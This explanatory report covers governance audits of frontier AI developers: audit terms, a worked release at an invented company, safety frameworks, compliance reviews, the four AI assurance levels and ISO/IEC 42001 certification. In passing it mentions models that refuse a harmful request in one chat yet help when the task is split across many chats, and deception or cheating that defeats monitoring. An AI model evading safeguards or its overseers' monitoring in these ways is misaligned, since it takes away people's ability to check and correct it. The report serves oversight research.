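# Governance audits of AI developers: examining how companies manage risk and decide what to release

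## What a governance audit examines

A governance audit is an independent examination of how an organization makes, documents and oversees decisions that affect safety. This report covers audits of frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Their most important decisions concern release, so an audit examines who may approve a new model, on what evidence and over whose objections, and what the board is told. The concern behind these audits is catastrophic risk, meaning a risk of mass casualties or very large damage.

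Listed companies, banks and public bodies have undergone this kind of scrutiny for decades, but AI developers mostly have not. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) reports that developers hire outsiders to test particular models and hold the usual security certificates, but it reports little evidence that anyone was checking their governance or whether they followed their own safety policies. Six US companies have since promised the White House that they will bring in an independent auditor for their internal controls, according to the Associated Press article *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026).

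### A release at an invented company

Larkspur, a hypothetical AI developer, has a new model, Heron, that is nearly ready. The company has published a safety framework, a policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it does when it finds them.

In early March, a testing team spends two weeks trying to get Heron to help with biological weapons and cyberattacks. The team should leave behind a test plan, dated results and a note of exactly which version of Heron it tested, since engineers keep changing a model until launch. A safety researcher then compares the results with the thresholds in the framework. Larkspur's biology threshold is the point at which a model could significantly help someone with an undergraduate science degree make a weapon, and the researcher concludes that Heron has crossed it. A memo should record that judgement, the name of the person who made it, the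 wording of the threshold and the version of the framework it comes from.

Larkspur must now strengthen its safeguards before launch. A review team attacks the filter that blocks dangerous biology questions and finds two ways around it. The team's report should list both, along with the tests it ran. Engineers fix one, and the other goes into the risk register, the company's list of identified risks, where every entry has an owner, a rating and planned measures. One reviewer thinks Larkspur should not launch until the second is fixed too, and she tells her manager in writing. Her objection should then go through an escalation path, the route from the person who raises a concern to someone with the power to act on it, with a record at each step of who received it and what they answered.

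On 2 April the safety committee recommends release, provided the engineers close the remaining gap within thirty days. Its minutes should include both the condition and the reviewer's objection. Two days later the chief executive signs the release approval, which is the recorded decision that a model may be used inside the company or by the public. A good approval lists the version of Heron, the papers the executive read and the condition. Customers get access on 6 April. The board learns of all this on 20 April from a two-page paper, and the minutes of that meeting should record the directors' questions.

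This process can fail even if everyone is honest. Engineers may have launched a later version than the one the testers saw, the objection may have stopped at the manager's desk, or the board paper may have omitted the open gap. Such failures, if they can be detected at all, usually appear as a mismatch between two records, which is why auditors care so much about paperwork that can look pointless to people inside the company.

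### The parts of an audit

Auditing terms are older than the AI industry and apply to it with little adjustment. ISO's *Guidelines for auditing management systems* (2026) defines the *auditor* as the person who conducts the audit and the *auditee* as the audited party, here Larkspur or some part of it. The *criteria* are the requirements against which the auditor compares the *evidence*, which consists of records, statements of fact and other relevant information that can be verified. She then makes a *finding* of conformity if the company has met a requirement, or of nonconformity if it has not. After considering all the findings, she reaches an overall result, which ISO calls a conclusion and financial auditors call an *opinion*.

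Suppose Larkspur's framework requires the chief executive's approval before any launch. That requirement is a criterion. The approval dated 4 April and the server log that records the first customers on 6 April are evidence. From the two dates, the auditor can make a finding that the approval came first. An opinion is a broader judgment, such as whether Larkspur controls its releases as it has promised to, and needs many findings to support it.

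Much of an audit's outcome depends on who picks the criteria. ISO allows auditors to use laws, published standards, the organization's own policies, or a combination of these. An outside check of whether a developer follows its own safety framework is a compliance review, which a company with an undemanding framework can pass easily. ISO also sorts audits by who conducts them: the company itself, a customer or other interested party, or an independent body such as a certifier or regulator. Even people auditing their own company should be independent of the activity they examine wherever practicable.

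### Design and operating effectiveness

The chief executive's sign-off is an internal control, a procedure meant to prevent or detect a failure. (The term does not refer to technical control of an AI model.) Auditors judge a control on its design and its operation. *AS 2201*, the US Public Company Accounting Oversight Board's standard for auditing the controls behind company accounts, defines both clearly. A control has *design effectiveness* if it would do its job when carried out as prescribed by competent people with the necessary authority. It has *operating effectiveness* if such people actually carry it out that way.

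Larkspur's sign-off could fail on design, meaning that it could be followed correctly for years and still prevent nothing. The rule might cover only public launches, when staff might have been using Heron on the company's own code since January. It might also let the chief executive sign without having seen the safeguard review.

To test whether the company follows its procedures, the auditor might compare the dates of the last eight release approvals with the launch dates in the server log. She might find that seven were signed before launch and the eighth two days after, because the executive was travelling and someone assumed the executive would approve. She would also check whether the engineers closed Heron's remaining gap within the thirty days.

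The PCAOB ranks the usual methods of testing a control by the strength of the evidence they ordinarily produce. From weakest to strongest, they are asking people, watching them work, reading the documents, and repeating the control oneself. Asking alone is never enough to conclude that a control works. At Larkspur, the auditor could repeat the control by comparing the raw test results with the thresholds herself and seeing whether she reaches the researcher's answer. She might also do a walkthrough, following one real case from start to finish with the people and records involved, and asking staff at each important step what they think the procedure requires.

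Under the PCAOB's accounting standard, auditors judge a weakness by what it could let through, whether or not anything went wrong, so the late eighth signature counts against Larkspur even if that model turned out to be harmless. This suits catastrophic risk, where weaknesses need to be found before they cause an accident. Another of the standard's rules fits less well. A control can count as effective without working every time, because the auditor seeks reasonable assurance rather than certainty. That is sensible for invoices, but if a control exists to stop one disastrous release, a single lapse may be enough to let that release through.

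Accountants also have a cross-check that safety auditors mostly lack. They audit the accounts as well as the controls, and an error that the controls should have caught is direct evidence that the controls are weak. A safety auditor at Larkspur has no comparable record of catastrophes to inspect. The closest substitute is testing the model, which is a different kind of work from auditing controls.

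### Testing the model, reviewing the product, auditing the organization

People use the word "audit" for several kinds of work. Someone who tests the AI model Heron checks what it can do, such as whether it gives a novice real help with a pathogen. Someone who reviews a product in use might check whether a bank's customer-service chatbot that runs on Heron gives customers wrong advice. A governance auditor asks who saw the pathogen result, what the framework required them to do about it, and whether they did it.

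Gomez and colleagues draw the boundaries a little differently, by level. The model level covers dangerous-capability tests and the reliability of refusals. The system level covers access controls, logging, incident response and the protection of a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model, which a thief could copy). The governance level covers board oversight, safety committees, release gates, escalation and the power to override. Gomez and colleagues expect results about models to become outdated fastest, because new ways of defeating a model's safeguards keep appearing, and results about governance to last longest.

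An auditor can assess each level correctly and still misjudge the company. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) uses "abstraction error" to mean treating an assessment of one component as an assessment of the whole. The paper points out that a model a company uses internally but never releases can cause harm, which a tester who sees only the public product would miss. A governance auditor can make the same mistake by relying on records alone. Larkspur's records could be in perfect order even though its testers lacked the skill or time to draw out what Heron can do. An auditor who read only the memo would not see that its judgement rested on a bad test.

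### The three lines

Larkspur relies on insiders as well as outsiders to catch its mistakes. Most large organizations divide the work of managing risk in a way that the Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA) long taught as the "three lines of defense." The IIA (2020) revised this framework and renamed it the Three Lines Model.

The first line consists of the people whose work creates the risks and who are responsible for managing them. At Larkspur, these are the teams that train Heron and put it on the market. The second line monitors those risks and challenges the first line. It includes compliance staff and the researcher who compares test results with the thresholds. The third line is internal audit, a unit that takes no part in releases, checks whether governance and internal controls work, and reports to the board. External auditors are not part of any of the three lines.

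The third line, internal audit, exists because directors otherwise learn about the company mainly from the managers they are supposed to oversee. The IIA's *Three Lines Model* describes internal audit as the board's "eyes and ears". Gomez and colleagues add that internal auditors should have unrestricted access to company information, which outsiders seldom get. They also repeat an older doubt about whether an internal audit unit can stay independent in a fast-moving company that its founder still runs.

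The separation between builders and monitors is less settled than the diagram suggests. According to the Chartered IIA's *Explained*, some organizations blend the two roles, while financial regulators insist on keeping them apart. AI companies are strongly tempted to blend them, because the people who best understand a model's dangers are often those who built it. If Larkspur's threshold researcher also helped to train Heron, she is checking her own work, and the auditor should report this.

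Outsiders have trouble seeing who holds authority even at the largest developers. For the *AI Safety Index* (2026), in which the nonprofit Future of Life Institute graded nine AI companies, expert reviewers read public documents and company survey answers. They could not tell which body inside Google DeepMind could halt a deployment independently of the executives, and they recommended that OpenAI end its leadership's power to override the company's internal Safety Advisory Group. These findings reflect what companies disclose; their internal rules may be clearer, and an auditor with access is well placed to find out.

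### What safety frameworks contain

A developer's safety framework is the most obvious source of criteria for a governance audit. Anthropic published the first in September 2023. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to publish one, and four more joined them later. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, lists twelve developers that had published a framework by December 2025: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and Nvidia. The most recent count, in Zhu's *Silent Revision* (2026), is also twelve. The Future of Life Institute lists Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek as having no published framework, and urges Mistral to publish a full one.

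METR found nine elements that recur, though few of them in every framework:

| Element | Frameworks with it, of 12 |
|---|---|
| Capability thresholds that call for new safeguards | 9 |
| Security for model weights | 11 |
| Safeguards on deployed models | 12 |
| Conditions for halting deployment | 9 |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 |
| Testing that draws out a model's full capabilities | 7 |
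| Timing and frequency of tests | 9 |
| Accountability, such as internal or outside oversight | 12 |
| A procedure for updating the framework | 12 |

By METR's count, three of the twelve frameworks lack the thresholds that Larkspur's researcher needed, so an auditor would have nothing to check that step against. Even where the elements are present, many commitments are too vague for anyone to determine whether the company kept them, according to Stelling and colleagues in *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025). By their scoring, a developer that adopted every leading practice now used by any of its peers would reach 54%, three times the current median.

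The criteria also change. METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of Anthropic's framework, four of them dated between February and May 2026, so findings about governance may go out of date sooner than expected. An auditor has to establish which version applied on the day of each decision, and developers do not always make that easy. Zhu traced commitments from one version to the next and checked whether the developer's own account of the revision told readers what had changed. For 64% of the material changes, the account did not identify both the commitment and the direction in which it had moved. The figure drops to 30% if changes that the account at least mentions are excluded. Three quarters of the changes weakened or removed a commitment. A language model did the first round of coding and Zhu alone settled the doubtful cases, so the exact percentages deserve some caution.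 Anthropic is an exception on disclosure because it publishes a marked-up comparison of the old and new text with each recent revision.

### Four views of what such audits are worth

People who take catastrophic risk from AI seriously disagree about whether a good audit result is evidence about the chance of a catastrophe. Brundage and colleagues want independent auditors to examine the whole organization, including its models, hardware and decision-making, with deep access to staff and confidential records. Others would have an outside body certify the developer's management system under the international standard ISO/IEC 42001. That system consists of the policies, roles and review cycles the developer uses to pursue safety. A third group favors embedded evaluators, outsiders who get access like an employee's for weeks or months and judge the risks for themselves. Some distrust process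 audits altogether, because a company can keep perfect records of a procedure that has little influence on what it builds.

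## The case for auditing the whole organization

People who want auditors to examine the whole company usually begin by pointing out the limits of model testing. A test result at Larkspur does not show whether anyone with authority read it, whether the company launched Heron anyway, or what its engineers were doing with the model in the meantime.

The last of these matters more as companies rely on models the public has never seen. In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed two successors to its Claude Mythos 5 model. SC Media's *Anthropic details new AI model, raises risk assessment for internal system tampering* (2026) reports that researchers were already relying heavily on the more capable one to write software and automate engineering work. According to the Future of Life Institute, OpenAI has indicated that external testing finished only after "some period of broad internal use".

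Safeguards can also be missing in places where nobody tests them. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, describes how Anthropic's filters against bioweapons requests were off for eleven months, across 133 million exchanges with contractors. Someone testing the filters on the public product could have found that they worked the whole time. Auditors routinely compare the systems that a safeguard should cover with the systems where it is running. That check might have found the gap, but the case doesn't prove it would have, because Anthropic disclosed the gap in its own report.

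Brundage and colleagues describe several forms of abstraction error, the mistake of judging a whole company by one part. Engineers might connect a model to new software, or loosen a filter, after the auditor has examined it. A model that refuses a harmful request in one chat may still help when a program splits the task across many chats. And a company may guard its public service well while leaving the model's weights easy to steal. They also argue that because a developer judges the safety of its own product while racing to sell it, its safety staff face pressure to narrow their tests or sign off early.

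In 2023, Jakob Mökander and colleagues proposed auditing large language models at three layers: the company that provides the model, the model itself, and the applications that people build on it. They called an audit of the company a governance audit. Jonas Schuett, one of the co-authors, argued separately that year that frontier developers need internal audit. Gomez and colleagues credit him as among the first to argue that internal audit could cover organizational risks that model tests can't detect. Schuett also warned that audits could conflict with release schedules and would need very specialized technical knowledge. Three later papers turn these arguments into designs.

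### Checking a developer against its own framework

The narrowest design is the compliance review. In *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks*, Homewood, Williams and colleagues (2025) work through the practical choices, starting with who should conduct the review. They rate the Big Four accounting firms highly on risk management, compliance work, reputation and handling secrets, but low on knowledge of AI. Evaluation organizations such as METR and Apollo Research have deep knowledge of AI but no experience of compliance reviews. The paper therefore favors pairing an accounting firm with an evaluation organization for any company that can afford both.

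The reviewers then need evidence, which the paper sorts into four kinds:

- *Structural* evidence, such as organization charts and board minutes, shows how the company intends to govern itself.
- *Procedural* evidence, such as process documents and approval emails, shows how it turns those intentions into steps.
- *Operational* evidence comes from interviews, meetings and walkthroughs, and shows what staff do.
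- *Technical* evidence includes test results, system logs and access to the models.

Compliance is hard to judge because many commitments are vague. A company might promise in its framework to "solicit internal and external feedback" on a report about a model's capabilities. A reviewer could judge the company against that sentence as written, which takes few resources and is easy for outsiders to follow but leaves a lot to interpretation. Alternatively, the company could first translate each commitment into specific internal controls. Homewood and colleagues give the example of keeping a safety case (a structured argument that a system is safe) accurate after launch. The reviewer would answer yes-or-no questions, such as whether two named people monitor it and whether staff review the threats every quarter.

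A third method grades the maturity of a company's processes on a five-point scale. If a company has committed to forecasting dangerous capabilities, for example, the lowest level means it does little or no forecasting. Level three, the usual target, means it forecasts consistently and uses the results in management decisions. Homewood and colleagues think this method probably goes further than a compliance review needs to.

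Translating commitments into controls makes the review more precise. But the company already wrote the framework, and now it or a firm it hires writes the controls too. A reviewer who tests only those controls could miss a commitment that the translation weakened.

Homewood and colleagues combine these choices into three packages, which also cover what the company publishes and what it does if it fails:

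| | Minimalist | More ambitious | Comprehensive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer | Big Four firm | Big Four firm and an AI evaluation firm | Big Four firm and experts in several fields |
| Evidence | Structural | Structural and procedural, plus staff interviews | All four kinds |
| Method | Grade the framework as written | A light set of controls | A detailed set of controls |
| Public disclosure | That a review took place | The overall result | A summary report |
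| Private disclosure to key outsiders | None | A summary report | Detailed results |
| Response to failure | No delay | Delay some actions until the company complies in a few key areas | Delay some actions until it complies in a broader set of key areas |
| Timing | When the company chooses | Yearly | Yearly |

The review packages differ so much that a company's claim to have had a compliance review means little by itself. Under the minimalist package, accountants would read board minutes and organization charts, and the company would announce that they had done so. The announcement might sound reassuring, but the public would learn almost nothing about compliance. The comprehensive package would give a reader good grounds to believe that the company did most of what it had promised.

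Homewood and colleagues expect reviews to improve behavior as well as reveal it. They cite research from other settings showing that employees performed better when they expected an audit, and note that staff sometimes tell reviewers about problems they have kept from senior management. Rivals would also get some evidence that a competitor was keeping its promises, which could ease the pressure to rush. But they also warn that reviewers want to keep large clients, and that staff may behave differently during a scheduled review. By May 2025, two developers, Anthropic and the Emirati company G42, had committed to commissioning such reviews.

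### An audit unit inside the company

An outside reviewer who comes once a year will miss a lot. The design that Gomez and colleagues proposed in December 2025 places auditors inside the company permanently. The chief audit executive, who leads them, reports directly to the board and proposes an audit plan for its approval. The plan focuses on the company's largest risks rather than covering each department in turn.

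Gomez and colleagues want each audit to cover models, the systems around them, and governance. They argue that governance audits are not enough on their own, although these are the cheapest and disrupt releases least because they rely mainly on interviews, documents and walkthroughs. Their example is Equifax, a credit-reporting company that had risk registers and written procedures for handling incidents but failed to patch known vulnerabilities, which attackers exploited in 2017. An auditor who checked only that the registers and procedures existed would have missed this failure.

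A company can staff the unit with its own employees or hire an outside firm, and both options have drawbacks. Employees know the company's systems and already work within its security arrangements, but outsiders may doubt their independence. Auditors recruited from the safety team may also end up examining controls they helped to design, so the paper recommends a cooling-off period. An outside firm looks more independent and brings established methods, but it must take sensitive information off the premises and may be selling the same client other services. Gomez and colleagues prefer to combine the two, with a permanent chief audit executive who brings in specialists for particular jobs and keeps the most sensitive material within the company.

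Companies in most industries audit their high-risk areas once a year. Major AI model releases are roughly 110 days apart, according to the paper, so about three could pass between annual audits. Annual audits may be enough for board oversight and other slow-changing arrangements. Gomez and colleagues suggest more frequent audits for the fastest-changing risks, rapid six-to-eight-week reviews after incidents, and automated monitoring of technical controls such as those on system access.

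Unrestricted access is hardest to justify for model weights, since each additional person with access increases the risk of theft. Gomez and colleagues accept some restrictions but insist that auditors acknowledge how these limit the audit. Without interviews, incident records and similar evidence, auditors can assess only the design of a control. If they cannot see technical evidence either, they should state that they offer limited assurance.

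The paper reasons from professional standards and other industries, and it has no results from an internal audit unit at a frontier developer. Even a good unit would report to the board, and the public would learn only what the company chose to publish, so most supporters also want outside review. Homewood and colleagues regard internal and external compliance reviews as complements. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded, takes a similar view of outside assessment and a company's internal governance.

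### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues propose the most ambitious design. They define frontier AI auditing as work by outsiders who have deep, secure access to non-public information. These auditors verify a developer's claims about safety and security, and evaluate its systems and practices against relevant standards, including laws, industry best practice, and the company's own policies. Audits also cover computing hardware, because a company that cannot account for its computing power may be training a model it has not disclosed to the auditors.

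Brundage works at AVERI, the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, a nonprofit that promotes this kind of auditing. Several co-authors belong to organizations, including METR and Apollo Research, that might carry out such audits, although according to the paper, co-authors do not necessarily endorse all of it. Homewood and Dreksler worked on both this paper and the one on compliance reviews, so the two papers should not count as independent endorsements.

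A few weeks with one model and several years inside a company justify very different degrees of confidence. The paper therefore defines four AI Assurance Levels, which describe how much an auditor has checked and how much she has taken on trust:

| Level | What the auditor gets | What a reader could conclude | What could remain hidden | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks or a few months; remote access to versions of one system, some documents, interviews with key staff | The auditor found no glaring problem in that system | Capabilities that take skill to draw out; gaps between documents and practice; any concealment | $300,000–600,000 |
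| 2, moderate | Months at least; deeper access to key systems, decision records, past incidents, interviews across departments | Practice matched policy in the areas the auditor sampled | Problems outside the sample; secret training runs; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| 3, high | Years; full access to models, processes and relevant staff, with continuous monitoring | Major undisclosed training runs and significant safety gaps are unlikely | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself; tampering in the hardware supply chain | Several million dollars a year |
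| 4, very high | Continuous work by several independent teams, with surprise inspections and tamper-evident records | The company is keeping agreed restrictions even if it is trying to cheat | Entirely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

At level 1, the auditor largely takes the company's word. At level 2, she begins to test governance seriously. She repeats a sample of the company's own model tests, reads release checklists and escalation logs, and asks staff in different departments how the company really makes decisions. This should catch a company that is negligent or publishes only its favorable test results, but probably not one determined to lie.

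Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 as the minimum for frontier AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. In January 2026, they expected level 2 to be feasible by mid-2026. They thought level 3 might follow in early 2027 and level 4 in late 2027, but only with significant investment soon. They called their cost estimates highly uncertain.

The paper gives an example of what an auditor might conclude at each level. At level 2, the auditor confirms that the company "followed" its release gate for one deployment, and at level 4, that it complied with agreed restrictions on training. None of the four examples is an estimate of the chance of catastrophe. The higher levels give better evidence that the company is doing what it agreed to do, but doing so reduces the danger only if it agreed to the right things.

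### When the company can rewrite the criteria

Brundage and colleagues accept that audits need meaningful standards. In a compliance review, the auditor checks the company against its own framework, which the company can change before the auditor arrives. Homewood and colleagues distinguish this from an *adequacy review*, in which the auditor judges whether the framework, and the way the company applies it, would be enough to control the risk.

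Anthropic's safety framework shows how much a revision can alter an audit. Earlier versions committed the company to reducing the risk from its own models to an acceptable level, whatever its competitors did. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, separates what the company plans to do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry. It describes the recommendations as measures that "we cannot commit to following" unilaterally.

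The new version does keep two firm commitments to delay, both of which depend on competitors. If Anthropic has, or is about to have, a highly capable model and there is clear evidence that nobody else will soon have one, it would wait until it could argue strongly that it had contained catastrophic risk, or until it no longer had a significant lead. If there is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make that argument, Anthropic would delay until its own protections were at least as good as theirs.

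An auditor could have tested the old commitment with evidence from inside Anthropic. To test the new ones, she would also need to know what other companies have built and how well they protect it. Anthropic concedes in the policy that it will often lack this information and will have to use its judgment. Even with access to every document and employee, the auditor might confirm only that executives made the judgment and wrote down their reasons.

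The change gave auditors less to hold Anthropic to, and the expert reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's index criticized it sharply. One thought it had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". The index also describes weaker commitments at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, and warns of a race to the bottom if each company may relax its rules because others have not adopted similar ones. Yet the reviewers gave Anthropic B−, the highest grade for safety frameworks among the nine companies, partly for its detailed thresholds and its provisions for outside review, which still offered auditors a larger role than its competitors did.

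Anthropic's main reason is a collective action problem. If one careful developer paused while the others continued, the companies with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one could no longer do useful safety research. Holden Karnofsky, who led the revision, adds in his personal account, *responsible scaling policy v3*, that some of the old requirements were distorting the company's safety work. He also accepts that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that it had committed to pausing even if others did not. The research organization GovAI gives the company some support in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, judging it better to be honest about constraints than to keep commitments that nobody will follow. It also worries that other developers will use the revision as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

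A clean compliance review is now weaker evidence that Anthropic would stop at a dangerous threshold, though the company may be right that a lone pause would do little good. Its policy provides for an outside compliance review about once a year, focused on "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee who runs the policy, propose any changes to it. The board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate governing body. So two of the people whose decisions the auditor examines also draft the criteria the auditor uses.

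They have used that power often. Anthropic lists four further versions of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* after 3.0, the latest effective from 8 July 2026. Some of the changes strengthened oversight. According to Anthropic's summary, version 3.2 allowed the Trust to request outside reviews of the company's risk reports and to approve the reviewers. Other changes seem to weaken oversight. Version 3.0 required "separate internal reviewers" to criticize each risk report, while version 3.4 asks only for comprehensive internal feedback. An auditor who found that a report's own drafters had supplied the feedback could have recorded a nonconformity in March, but would have a much weaker case in August. Version 3.4 also says that Anthropic "would strongly consider pausing" in situations its commitments do not cover, a promise that is hard to break because it requires only consideration.

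Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists updates made since the previous report to the thresholds for automated AI research and for novel biological and chemical weapons. A company may have good scientific reasons for such updates, but an auditor who checks only whether staff applied the current threshold correctly will not find out whether it is safer than the old one.

Anthropic's outside reviews of risk reports partly fill this gap, because the reviewers assess the company's reasoning and may publish their disagreements. Under version 3.4, however, a review is required only if the Trust requests one, or if the public report omits information that matters to the risk assessment and Anthropic itself concludes that a model has crossed its threshold for automated AI research.

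In November 2026, one such review disagreed with the developer on substance. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models it covered was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. A reviewer who checked only procedure could have confirmed that Anthropic had completed every required step without asking whether it had judged the threshold correctly.

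## The case for certifying the management system under ISO/IEC 42001

Supporters of certification want auditors to check AI developers against ISO/IEC 42001 because a developer cannot rewrite an international standard the way it can rewrite its own safety framework. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) published the standard in December 2023. It covers the policies, roles and review cycles that make up a company's management system for AI. Anyone can buy the text, so outsiders can find out what the auditor was supposed to check.

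Private certification bodies, not ISO or IEC, award the certificates, and accreditation bodies check the certifiers. According to Sigman's *ISO 42001* (2025), an accreditor reviews a certifier's procedures and watches it carry out an audit every year. The certifier also returns to each company every year.

Customers already ask for the certificate. Sigman reports that Microsoft requires it from some suppliers that use AI in high-risk ways. In August 2026, the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA) called the standard "AI's first global trust mark" but noted that doubts about private certification remain.

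The White House accord of September 2026 gave supporters another argument. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that the signatories promised independent assessments without defining who may conduct them or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could keep the same promise with assessments of very different rigor. Desai wants minimum qualifications for assessors and, where appropriate, accreditation. As the article discloses, Desai runs Schellman, a firm that sells accredited AI assurance. Schellman also certified Anthropic. The accord does have this gap, but Schellman stands to gain from Desai's proposal for filling it.

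### What the standard requires

The standard, ISO/IEC's *Information technology* (2023), applies to any organization that provides or uses AI, so a law firm with a chatbot and a company training frontier models must meet the same requirements, which begin at clause 4.

Clause 4 requires the company to decide and document the management system's scope, meaning which parts of the company it covers. The company must consider what customers, regulators and other interested parties require, but it decides which of those requirements the system will address. The clause also requires every company to determine whether climate change is a relevant issue, but has no similar requirement for weapons or mass casualties.

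Clause 5, on leadership, requires top management to set an AI policy, provide resources, and assign responsibility for meeting the standard and for reporting on how well the management system works. Under a note in the definitions, if the management system covers only part of an organization, "top management" means the people who run that part. Larkspur could certify just the division that sells Heron to businesses, and the leadership duties would fall on the head of that division. The auditor might never meet the chief executive who signs the release approvals.

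Clause 6, on planning, contains the *risk assessment* and *risk treatment*. The company has to:

1. set criteria that separate acceptable risks from unacceptable ones;
2. identify its AI risks and assess their consequences for the company, for individuals and for societies, along with their realistic likelihood "where applicable";
3. compare the results with its criteria and rank the risks;
4. choose measures to deal with them, and check these against a reference list in Annex A in case it has missed something necessary;
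5. write a *statement of applicability*, which lists the measures it considers necessary and justifies what it has included and excluded;
6. have designated managers approve the plan and accept whatever risk remains.

A separate *impact assessment* covers how a system's deployment, intended use and foreseeable misuse could affect people outside the company. Catastrophic risk comes into scope through foreseeable misuse. Larkspur names biological weapons in its own framework, so an auditor could reasonably object if the company's impact assessment omitted them.

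The later clauses cover running and correcting the system. Clause 9 requires monitoring, *internal audit*, and *management review*, in which managers consider how the system is performing. The company may hire an outsider to do the internal audit. Clause 10 requires *corrective action* when somebody finds a nonconformity, which ISO/IEC define as eliminating the cause and preventing a recurrence. Besides obtaining the missing approval, Larkspur would therefore have to find out why its engineers were able to launch a model without it.

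Annex A contains 38 reference controls in nine groups. 365agents' *ISO/IEC 42001*, a page from a company that sells voice agents, lists the groups:

- AI policies
- internal organization
- resources for AI systems
- assessing impacts
- the AI system life cycle
- data
- information for interested parties
- use of AI systems
- relationships with customers and other third parties

A company can leave out an Annex A control if it gives a reason, and it can add its own controls. Google Cloud's *ISO/IEC 42001* is therefore accurate in saying that the standard "does not mandate specific AI controls". Manimbo, who leads Schellman's ISO and AI services, points out in *Understanding ISO 42001* that the standard also does not regulate what an AI system produces. Annex C suggests safety, security and robustness as possible objectives, but only for information.

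A company also gets little help in measuring its risks. Galdon Clavell, Accuosto and Gohar (2026), in *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy*, complain that rules of this kind presuppose that an evaluator can turn a word like "accuracy" or "fairness" into something measurable, and offer limited guidance on how. (They work at Eticas, an audit firm that sells a method for doing it.)

ISO/IEC 42001's definition of *effectiveness* has a similar gap. It defines effectiveness as the extent to which a company carries out its planned activities and achieves its planned results, so a company with modest plans can count as fully effective. Under the PCAOB's auditing standard, by contrast, a control is effective in design only if it would achieve its purpose.

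### From application to certificate

Tamura (2025), a manager at Schellman, describes the steps from the auditor's side in *What to Expect in the ISO 42001 Certification Process*. Larkspur would first define its scope, write its policies and carry out the risk and impact assessments. Some companies also pay for a trial run, called a readiness assessment.

The *stage 1* audit is mainly a document review and typically lasts one or two days. The auditors read the scope, the policies, the method for rating risks and the statement of applicability, and talk to the people who run the system. They check whether the system's design meets the standard. Larkspur can address any concerns before stage 2, which usually follows within four to twelve weeks. If the gap is longer than six months, Larkspur may have to repeat stage 1.

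In *stage 2*, the auditors examine whether staff follow the system. They interview people, observe procedures, read records and check the Annex A controls that Larkspur has declared applicable. Tamura estimates that this takes three to nine days or more, and Sigman estimates one to three weeks depending on the scope. At a closing meeting, the auditors report any nonconformities and whether they recommend certification. Larkspur has to address the nonconformities before it gets the certificate.

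The certificate lasts three years. The auditors return in the second and third years for *surveillance* visits. These take about a third as long as the original audit and often cover only a sample of the controls. To stay certified after that, the company needs a full *recertification* audit. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, had its first surveillance audit in November 2025 and reported no findings.

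On Tamura's figures, the two stages together could take as little as four days, whereas even the lowest of Brundage and colleagues' four assurance levels involves weeks or months of work on a single system. The yearly visits are also infrequent for this industry. At the release pace Gomez and colleagues describe, Larkspur might launch three models between visits, and the sample might include none of the decisions to release them.

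### What certifiers must prove

A certifier could be incompetent or too friendly with its client. ISO/IEC's *Requirements for bodies providing audit and certification of artificial intelligence management systems* (2025), usually called ISO/IEC 42006, addresses both problems.

It bars certifiers from advising certification clients on managing AI, information security, data protection or risk. They also may not carry out a client's internal audits, even under the name "inspection" or "assessment", or outsource the certification audit to another firm. These rules address the risk of auditors checking their own advice, but they do less about Homewood and colleagues' worry that reviewers want to keep large clients, since companies still choose their certifier.

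Auditors need a university-level education or equivalent training, at least four years of full-time work in IT or data protection, and at least one year of experience with AI. They also need 24 hours of training and recent experience auditing management systems. Team leaders need more audit experience, but until the end of 2027, information security audits under ISO/IEC 27001 can replace some of the required AI audits.

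Someone with this background could competently check whether Larkspur followed its procedure for rating risks, but she probably wouldn't know whether Heron could help someone make a pathogen. The certifier must make sure the team understands the client's sector and technology, so it could bring in a biologist, but the minimum qualifications don't include expertise in weapons.

Before the audit, the certifier must ask whether the client will withhold any relevant records, such as source code or evidence that controls work. If the certifier decides that it cannot audit the management system adequately without them, the audit cannot go ahead until the client grants access. By contrast, Gomez and colleagues would let an internal auditor in that position continue and report limited assurance.

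ISO and IEC published these rules in July 2025, about nineteen months after the standard itself. Tesseract Academy's *The Only Public Crosswalk to ISO 42001 Names Zero of Its Controls* (2026) explains that until then, accreditors assessed certifiers against older, more general requirements. AWS, Google Cloud and Anthropic all announced their first certificates during that period. Tesseract, a consultancy that sells checks on such claims, warns buyers that the assurance behind early certificates is different, though it does not consider them worthless.

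### Which developers hold certificates

CEPA lists AWS, Google Cloud, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and IBM as certificate holders. Their certificates vary a good deal in scope. IBM's, for example, covers the management system for one family of open models, Granite, according to Gauthier and Leist in *IBM becomes first major open-source AI model developer to earn ISO 42001*.

Anthropic (2025) announced in January that Schellman had certified its AI management system. The company described the certificate as independent validation that it had a comprehensive framework for identifying, assessing and mitigating risks. Its help pages list the certificate among the credentials for commercial products such as Claude for Work and its API.

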